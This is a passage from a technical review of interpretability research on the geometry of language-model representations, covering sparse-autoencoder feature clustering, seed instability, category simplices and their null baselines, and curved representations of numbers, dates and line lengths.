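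The clear parallelograms are therefore in activations, not in SAE directions, and finding them required labels. LDA can separate examples by arbitrary labels when there are more dimensions than examples, so repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would be a natural control.

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues searched for groups without using labels. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 directions at layer 12 were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped directions whose activity was correlated, regardless of where the directions pointed. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for chat and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

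They then checked whether these groups also occupied separate regions of the space. The groups overlapped with clusters based on cosine similarity, and a classifier could predict a direction's group from the direction itself. Compared with shuffled labels and random directions, the two results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance. The relationship is therefore not a fluke, but it may be modest, since with 16,000 directions even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The groups are also very coarse, closer to types of document than to concepts.

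At the largest scale, Li and colleagues examine the shape of the whole set of directions. If the directions were spread evenly, the variances along their principal components would be nearly equal. At layer 12, the variance along the n-th component instead fell roughly as n^(−0.47), which makes the hundredth about 11% of the first. At layer 0, where the exponent was −0.24, it would be about 33%. Li and colleagues also conclude that the directions are most strongly clustered in the middle layers, but they report lower values of their clustering measure there, even though they define it so that more clustering gives a higher value.

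### Dense regions among the directions

In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024) tried to find much smaller groups using only cosine similarity. They used HDBSCAN, the algorithm Laurito and colleagues used to find the Banana and Shed clusters, which labels everything outside dense regions as noise. It placed less than 10% of the directions in clusters at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about 35% at the best layer of GPT-2 Small. One would expect this many isolated directions if most features in superposition are nearly perpendicular.

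Some of the remaining clusters were easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 contained 17 directions for compass points, including four for "north" and five for "west". Another contained directions for days of the week and "yesterday", and its two main components showed a curve like the weekday circle. A third contained 11 directions whose automatically written descriptions included punctuation, numerical values and olive oil. Together, the directions were clearly about recipes, but the separate descriptions often missed this. These are selected examples, with no count of how many clusters made sense and no comparison with random groups.

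### Three ways to represent a circle

Bhalla and colleagues asked what happens to a curved feature when an SAE has to describe it with straight directions. They model an activation as a sum of points on a few shapes:

x = Σᵢ mᵢ

where i runs over the shapes present and mᵢ is a point on shape i. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, it reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use it as a model to reason with, and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

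A circle of radius 1 shows the options. Its point at angle θ is

m(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · b

where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. In *compact capture*, the SAE reserves a and b for the circle and uses both for every point. In *shattering*, it spreads many directions around the circle and activates only the nearest one. The average squared error is then 6.5% of the squared radius with seven evenly spaced directions, and 0.6% with 24. In *dilution*, several neighbouring directions are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually around the circle. With 24 directions, for example, five might be active at a time.

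All three can reconstruct the circle well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one an SAE has learned. In the last two, each direction looks like a detector for one small range of values, so someone who reads them one by one may never notice the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues count two directions as enough for a circle, but an SAE's strengths can't be negative, so a and b reach only the quarter of the circle between them. Covering the rest takes a third direction or a suitable offset. Their theorem on compact capture avoids this problem by assuming that an idealised search computes the strengths instead of the SAE's encoder. The theorem also requires that any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the shape fills. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. Neighbours among 24 directions spaced evenly around a circle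 have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that has split a circle finely.

### A test with known shapes

To see which solution training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They used eight types of shape, including circles, spheres and helices, with six versions of each. Every activation was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 directions to be active at once.

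For each shape, the researchers selected about as many directions as the shape has dimensions and measured how much of the shape's contribution those directions could reconstruct. The score peaked when about four directions could be active at once. Unrelated shapes shared directions when fewer could be active, and allowing many more led to dilution, where redundant directions respond to each point.

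The position of the peak is puzzling because the shapes fill 2.6 dimensions on average, so rebuilding four of them should take about ten active directions, not four. The test is easier than one on real activations in one respect, because all 48 shapes together need at most 126 dimensions and would fit into the 128 available without superposition.

### Regrouping directions by their activity

When a shape is spread over many directions, a researcher has to put them back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when direction i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

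exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of directions. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly i and j are tied together once the model has accounted for all the other directions. Simply counting how often two directions are active together would give high scores to any pair of very common directions, and to pairs linked only through a third.

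With only two directions, the coupling is

J = ¼ log(p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁))

where p₁₁ is the share of activations in which both are active, p₀₀ the share in which neither is, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only one. Suppose each is active 10% of the time. If they are independent, both are active 1% of the time and J is 0. If both are active 5% of the time, J is 0.71, and if both are active only 0.1% of the time, it is −0.63.

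| Representation of the shape | Directions used | Active at each point | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | Few | The same ones | Positive |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few | Negative |
| Dilution | Many | Several, overlapping | Mixed |

The algorithm groups directions by the absolute value of J, because two directions can be parts of the same shape whether they strongly tend to activate together or strongly tend not to. It then checks whether each group's activity has only a few main components. On the artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes even when compact capture had failed.

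Cosine similarity can miss such groups. Two directions are enough to represent a circle, but they may be perpendicular, just like two unrelated directions. When many directions share a circle, only neighbours have a high similarity, and those on opposite sides have a similarity of −1. Linking neighbours can still recover the ring if they are close enough. With seven evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. With five, the similarity is 0.31, so none of the directions would be linked.

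There is less evidence from a real model. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined known concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstructing a concept's shape took far more directions than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. When the concept was years, some directions depended on the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others depended on the decade.

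They then compared ways of grouping nine directions. Labels had linked three of them to colours, three to days and three to temperature. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is. Cosine similarity did not separate them clearly. Nine directions are too few to show whether the Ising model is worth its extra complexity. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, a study of GPT-2 Small, had also grouped directions that are active together, and one group tracked the position within a web address.

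The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary without labels, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show what share of the groups is meaningful.

It is also hard to tell whether two rare directions are active together less often than chance predicts. The dictionary had 32,768 directions, with an average of 64 active at a time, so a typical direction is active on about 0.2% of tokens. Two statistically independent directions would both be active on only about four tokens in a million, so detecting a real difference from chance takes many millions of tokens. Directions for unrelated subjects, such as cooking and computer code, may also be active together less often than chance predicts. Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround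 until better methods exist. Goodfire, the company behind the study, reports in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that it is designing new architectures to find such shapes.

### Different seeds, different directions

Any grouping of directions also depends on which directions the SAE learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting values. They paired the directions of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 32,768 directions each for one MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their directions. Two with 131,072 directions each for an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared directions had good explanations, so one training run misses features that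 another finds.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes cause some of this instability. Rotating a set of evenly spaced directions around a circle does not change its reconstruction error, so training with different seeds can produce different directions for the same circle. Paulo and Belrose had already raised the possibility that training with different seeds produces different approximations of nonlinear features.

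Rotation alone can't explain the mismatches for a simple circle, though. If four or more evenly spaced directions cover the circle, each is within 45 degrees of a counterpart after any rotation. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.707, which counts as a match under the usual threshold. The mismatches would have to come from shapes with more dimensions, uneven spacing, or directions that mix several features.

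Bhalla and colleagues did not test the explanation across seeds. The closest they came was comparing different types of SAE. The directions agreed poorly between types, but the patterns of activity agreed well on points from a known shape.

In the closest test, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable directions filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they filled was similar from run to run. One would expect this if training with each seed produced different directions within the same subspace.

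Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Directions spread evenly over the plane should match more often, so some of the learned directions probably mixed in other features.

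These results show that a shared subspace can cause instability, but the subspaces in the test were flat, not curved. In GPT-2, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, far more than any single circle or curve would need. The descriptions of these directions mostly concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which are not obviously pieces of a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

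They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a null baseline. Automatic explanations of the resulting directions could still score well, but the share of directions that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. Comparing seeds therefore detects a failure that can go unnoticed when the descriptions are plausible.

Instability can occur even without curves. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial data entirely from straight directions. The average cosine similarity between the true directions and those learned by a common type of SAE fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. SAEs trained from different seeds generally learned less similar directions when they recovered the true ones less well.

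Choi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between seeds to the encoder, which chooses the active directions in a single step. They replaced it with a search for the best strengths for each activation and added a penalty against redundant directions. In two small language models and two vision models, the average similarity between matched directions from different seeds rose to 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six existing methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. *Aligned Training* (2026) also improved agreement in Gemma-2-2B by tying each encoder direction to its decoder direction. Rarity probably contributes to the instability too. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions were active less than half as often as stable ones, which fits the theory of Peng and colleagues that SAEs recover the most common features first.

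Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because runs that start in the same place may agree for that reason alone. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), an ordinary SAE that always started from the same k-means centroids was more stable than one with a geometric constraint designed for stability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that groups of directions might be more reproducible than single ones. But when Choi and colleagues clustered the directions of SAEs trained on a vision model and compared the sizes of matching clusters between runs, the rank correlation was only 0.22 for one existing type of SAE, compared with 0.95 for their own method. One could test the geometric explanation directly by taking a known curve in a language model's activations, training many SAEs that differ only in seed, and checking whether the directions that cover the curve change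 between runs while each run still recovers the curve itself.

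## Categories as simplices, tested against random baselines

Kinds of animal have no natural order, so we wouldn't expect them to lie on a ring as the weekdays do. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that they form a simplex, a triangle or its counterpart in another number of dimensions. Three points not on one line form a triangle, four not in one plane form a tetrahedron, and so on. They also proposed that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the differences between kinds of animal, such as the step from mammal to bird.

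The points here are unembedding vectors, not activations. A model's last matrix contains one for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation.

### The causal inner product

The model's predictions don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Multiplying these vectors by an invertible matrix A, and the final activations by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every score unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore use meaning to choose how to measure angles. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is any rule for computing dot products that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular.

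In practice they estimate it by whitening:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and γ̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the unembedding vectors. After whitening, the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the displacements (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so an angle of about 11 degrees becomes a right angle.

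Each category w then gets a vector ℓ_w. Ideally, every word in the category has the same dot product with ℓ_w, equal to ‖ℓ_w‖², so "dog" and "cat" count equally as animals. Every word outside the category should have a dot product of 0.

Suppose that after whitening, all mammal words are at (3, 0, 0, 0), bird words at (0, 3, 0, 0), fish words at (0, 0, 3, 0) and plant words at (0, 0, 0, 3). The vectors for mammal, bird and fish are the first three points, which form an equilateral triangle. The vector for animal is the centre of that triangle, (1, 1, 1, 0). Its dot product is 3 with every animal word and 0 with every plant word. The step from mammal to bird, (−3, 3, 0, 0), has a dot product of −3 + 3 = 0 with the animal vector. Moving the final activation along the animal vector therefore makes all animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. The step from animal to mammal,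 (2, −1, −1, 0), is also perpendicular to the animal vector, because the animal vector's squared length is 3, the same as its dot product with mammal.

Park and colleagues prove that these right angles follow from their definition of a category vector. They also prove that categories must form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If mammal, bird and fish were on one line, any step along it that made fish more likely would also change the odds between mammal and bird.

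### Results on WordNet

Park and colleagues looked for such vectors in Gemma-2B, whose unembedding vectors have 2,048 numbers, and got similar results when they repeated the main tests on Llama-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words with a form of linear discriminant analysis, so this is a targeted search with labels.

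They divided each word's dot product with the category vector by ‖ℓ_w‖², so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0. The fitted vectors therefore generalise to new words because related words have related vectors.

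The cosine between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. But the reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds changed more than threefold for many individual pairs. This intervention also measures the same geometry as the cosines, because at the last layer the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two word vectors.

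### Emotions, nonsense and a random matrix

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not show the pattern. One set was five lists of unrelated words, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories also formed a simplex, and their vectors looked perpendicular in the same kind of plot. The animal categories still formed a simplex after the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

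A few points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, because they fail to do so only if one of them lies exactly in the flat space through the others. Even a regular simplex would prove little, since random vectors of equal length are all nearly the same distance apart in that many dimensions. Theory also gives a reason to expect simplices at the last layer of a trained network. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work on "neural collapse", in which the categories of a trained classifier converge to the corners of a simplex, and later extensions of that work to language models.

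The size of the simplex is more informative than its existence. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the first version of the challenge, repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animals. This is expected because unrelated vectors mostly cancel when averaged, so the average of 100 is about a tenth as long as each vector.

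High dimension also explains many of the right angles, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 1/45. The right angle between a parent and the step to its child also follows from the arithmetic in the example with mammals, birds and fish. That arithmetic works whatever the words mean, as long as the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long and the parent's word list contains the child's. Whitening pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular and equally long, and a hierarchy places each child's list inside its parent's. Golechha and colleagues make this argument with six letters of the alphabet. They add the word vectors, which does not make the parent perpendicular to the step to its child, but the argument holds if the vectors are averaged instead.

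Whitening greatly changes the geometry. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that in two vision models, the leading directions carried 66 to 69% of the vectors' squared length. In one of them, CLIP, these were 95 of the 768 directions, so after whitening they carry only 12%. In Gemma, the hierarchy's right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues skipped the whitening. Whitening can still be useful, since *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that an SAE trained on unembedding vectors gave no meaningful features without it.

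### The reply and its controls

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines but disputed the result for emotions. Golechha and colleagues had reported that joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Their plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical value for random directions. A positive cosine makes sense because both are emotions. Park also pointed to a stricter prediction for simplices, that a category's words gather at its corner, and conceded that in practice the words are slightly dispersed.

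A revised version of the paper added three controls to the test for right angles. The first replaced each parent with a random category, which made the cosine strongly negative. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, then r · (c − r) = −‖r‖², and the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71 whatever the model has learned.

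The second control shuffled the word vectors but kept the lists. The cosine stayed near 0, so nested lists were enough to produce the right angle. In the third, the researchers also fitted each category's vector to a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled word vectors and stayed near 0 for the original ones.

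A short calculation shows where the −0.2 comes from. If the word vectors are unrelated and each category vector is a plain average, the expected cosine is about

−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4)

where N is the number of words in the parent and n the number in the child. It is −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a third. The parent's average contains sampling noise that the child's average doesn't share. Real categories avoid this because their words have a lot in common, so the average hardly depends on which 70% one picks. The third control is thus good evidence that the words in a category have related vectors, but weaker evidence about right angles. For plain averages, the dot products of a parent with the steps to its children, weighted by the number of words in each child, add up to exactly zero if the children make up the whole parent. Values around zero are guaranteed,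 and only a narrow scatter would support the theory.

The comparison between siblings is more convincing. In Gemma, categories with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors. Shuffling removed this similarity, but parents still resembled their children because their lists overlapped. In the worked example, mammal and bird have a cosine of 0, so all the right angles can exist even when siblings aren't similar. The similarity between siblings is the finding best supported by the controls, but it is also the least new, because researchers have known since the early word embeddings that related words have similar vectors.

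### Two later searches

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adds attributes such as "can fly" to the hierarchy. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. Xiong proves that these regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that contains both and a broadest concept contained in both. But the proof holds for any table of yes/no entries, even a random one, so it is not evidence about language models.

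The evidence is how well the model's table matches one that GPT-4o filled in for WordNet concepts. For animals in Llama-3.1-8B, fitted directions scored 82.5 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for a baseline using averages and 45.3 for a random baseline. The scores for predicting which concepts include which others were 77.1, 66.7 and 47.3, respectively. Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters did somewhat better, especially on abstract concepts. These baselines don't show whether a direction detects the attribute or only the family, since a direction for birds would also do well on "can fly". Testing on exceptions such as penguins would help distinguish the two.

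Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for simplices in which a point's position between the corners has a meaning. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences with hidden states have such simplices, where each corner stands for a state and a point's position represents how probable each state is. Levinson grouped the directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B into sets that each span a small subspace, then fitted a simplex to each set's part of the activations. Thirteen sets passed a screen for shape, compared with three from a random grouping with the same distribution of sizes.

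The next test was whether position in the simplex predicted the next token's probabilities better than any single SAE feature in the set. Five of the thirteen real sets passed and none of the three random sets did. This is suggestive, but if the five passes had been distributed at random among the sixteen sets, all three random sets would still have failed 29% of the time. Steering didn't separate real sets from random ones, since the real sets scored from 0.12 to 0.42 and the random sets from 0.15 to 0.36.

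### Interpretable features in untrained networks

SAE features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

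In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so "cat" had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell close to chance. The features found in random networks therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector. One explanation they suggest is that the inputs are already sparse sums of directions. If x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries, then Wx = (WD)z for any matrix W, so random weights change the directions but keep the sum sparse.

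But in the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025), which made the same comparison on Pythia-1B, found that the trained model did only slightly better on descriptions but clearly better when a few features were used to predict a labelled property.

### What a baseline has to hold fixed

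A null baseline should remove the property being claimed and keep everything else that could produce the result. The baselines above differ in what they remove.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense categories | Word vectors, whitening, fitting method | Shared meaning within a category |
| Shuffled word vectors | Lists and their overlaps, the full set of vectors | The link between a word and its vector |
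| Random sets of SAE directions | Distribution of set sizes, fitting method | Similarity within a set |
| Random weights | Text, architecture, a consistent vector per token | Everything learned in training |
| New noise for every token | Text, trained weights | Consistent token vectors |

A baseline for a claim about right angles in a hierarchy has to keep the same number of dimensions, whitening, fitting method, and list sizes and overlaps. The random parent fails because it also removes the overlap. The baseline has to go through the same selection too, so a researcher who inspects 1,000 clusters and reports the ten clearest should compare them with the ten clearest of 1,000 random clusters.

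A baseline with random weights can show whether a pattern requires training, but a baseline for claims about context also has to hold the current token fixed. In the coherence test on the k-means tree, the judge could have recognised a cluster of the word "in" by the repeated word alone. If the decoys were also occurrences of "in", drawn from other clusters of that word, the judge would have to use the context to tell them apart.

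## Numbers, dates and line lengths as curves

A researcher who already knows which variable to look for can average the activations for each of its values. For example, averaging over many unrelated texts that contain the number 42 cancels most of the variation from context and leaves mostly the model's representation of 42. For numbers, dates and line lengths, the averages for successive values trace curves through several dimensions. Finding such a curve is much easier than showing that the model computes with it.

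### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 360 whole numbers and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. This splits a sequence into waves of different periods. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in almost a straight line. They combined both patterns in one formula for the activation of a number a:

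h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix that gives each of the nine components a direction and a size. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four, the curve goes around four circles at once while moving along a line. Choosing the periods took some judgement. The wave with period 2 disappeared when the analysis covered 361 numbers instead of 360, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

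Telling numbers apart takes much less precision on circles than on a line. If activations can vary by only 2 units in any direction, the numbers 0 to 99 are 0.02 apart on a line. On a circle of radius 1 with a period of 10, neighbouring numbers are 2 sin 18° ≈ 0.62 apart, and this circle determines the last digit. A second circle with a period of 100 then only has to separate numbers that differ by 10, which are also 0.62 apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding by position on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

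One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the activation at the first number in a sum with the helix's point for another number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying in the full activation. Using nine principal components instead raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09, so the helix preserves the information used in addition better than these alternatives of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the helix leaves out something that GPT-J uses in those tasks.

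Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this account, since more than 70% of its wrong numbers were off by exactly 10, as would happen if the circle for the last digit worked and another failed. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step that combines the two angles, and the evidence was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

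### Whose shape is it?

Many quantities in an arithmetic problem depend on one another, so a shape found for one of them may belong to another. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues examined this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) for 108 concepts, such as carries and the digits of the answer, using addition and multiplication problems given to the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. They took all activations at the equals sign and repeated the analysis at five layers, with three ways of preparing them.

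Without any preparation, the average activations varied with the concept's value more than expected by chance in 89% of cases. The directions for different concepts also overlapped heavily, with 78 to 91% of concept pairs closer together than random subspaces would be.

To identify shapes, Kumar and colleagues used a Bayesian score that rewards a good fit and penalises flexibility the data don't require. A ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles) won all 338 comparisons that had a decisive winner. The ordinary helix scored best in only 2 of 1,457 fits. This counts less against the earlier work than it seems to, because the ribbon includes the helix as a special case, and the helix they tested had one period instead of four.

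Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape came from its own concept or from related ones. Concepts can be related, as in 23 × 17 = 391, where the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. They removed the directions of related concepts and fitted each shape again. They called a shape "owned" if its advantage over a plain smooth curve grew, and "inherited" if it did not. Of 1,330 shapes, 81% were inherited, including every shape for a carry or a digit of the answer.

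For the last digit in multiplication, that result was almost guaranteed. The average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of those for the products 1, 21 and 81, so removing every direction that separates the products also removes every direction that separates the digits. Even a model with a circle dedicated to last digits would fail this test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that "inherited" is the expected result here. The label is therefore a reason to be cautious about crediting a shape to one concept, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use that concept.

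To test whether the model uses these directions, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along them with its average. Replacing it in all the directions from which a concept could be read lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average, and replacing it only in the directions the concept's shape occupies, at most five, lowered accuracy by 7.7. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as owned ones (42% and 41%). Only 46 of the 1,330 shapes passed all the tests, and that number depends heavily on the thresholds and the ownership rule. These removals are also weak evidence that the shape itself matters, since they would do the same damage if the ten digits were ten clusters in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement test is more specific to shape, because it moved the activation to a point calculated from the formula.

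### Counting the characters in a line

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to compute how long the lines are, how many characters the current line already has, and whether the next word will fit, but its input tokens don't come with character counts. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

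Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count within the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation between them. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the counts lie on a line, because a winding curve can also advance steadily in one direction.

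The bends are useful because attention heads compare vectors by their dot products. The current token carries the count so far, while the line break at the end of an earlier line carries that line's width. In a simplified version, place count i at angle iα on a circle and width k at angle kα. If a head's matrices turn the count by a further δα, the dot product is

cos((i + δ − k)α)

The dot product is largest when k − i = δ, so the head responds when δ characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

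The weights of several attention heads align the directions for character counts with those for line widths. In the residual stream, count and width directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count is closest to the equal width. One head's matrices align each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such pattern. The model needs several aligning heads with different offsets, because a single head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left on the line as with 17.

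Near the end of the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at identifying line breaks, where guessing would score 0.5.

Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace seriously worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Claude broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, without changing the line's length. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break.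 With most of the 180 character pairs they tried, the line break remained the top prediction. The measured weights are the strongest evidence, because shifting one curve along another by a fixed number of characters would make no sense if the counts were unordered clusters.

SAE features cover the same curve in pieces. Ten features track the character count in a 10-million-feature dictionary from an SAE variant that covers several layers. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at once, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges, so these features don't show the instability that other SAE features do, although some also split by line width.

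Gurnee and colleagues also used these features to find the mechanism. They had started with probes and interventions and made little progress. They were looking for a single direction, and they didn't know to separate the line width from the current count, or that the width appears only at line breaks. The features, found without labels, helped them identify the right variables, and labels for those variables then let them find the shape. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on artificial text with known counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports that automatic descriptions of SAE features often miss their role in counting.

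### Testing rival shapes

A picture of a curve may suggest a circle to one person and a horseshoe to another. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turns the question into a contest between distances. If y is a date, scaled so that the year runs from 0 to 1, the hypothesis of a line predicts the distance |yᵢ − yⱼ| between two dates. A circle predicts

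d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|))

and clusters predict 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others. From 1 January to 31 December is almost 1 on the line and almost 0 on the circle. For each hypothesis, the method finds the linear map W into three dimensions that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of activations x. It then measures the remaining error on held-out activations, and the shape with the lowest error wins.

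Tiblias and colleagues gave models short stories about three people and a question about them, and took activations at the last token of the question. The activations for dates usually fitted a circle best, and those for durations usually fitted a line with a logarithmic scale. When the question asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters instead. The circle is slightly odd, because the question was who did something first, and a line would be better for ordering dates within a year.

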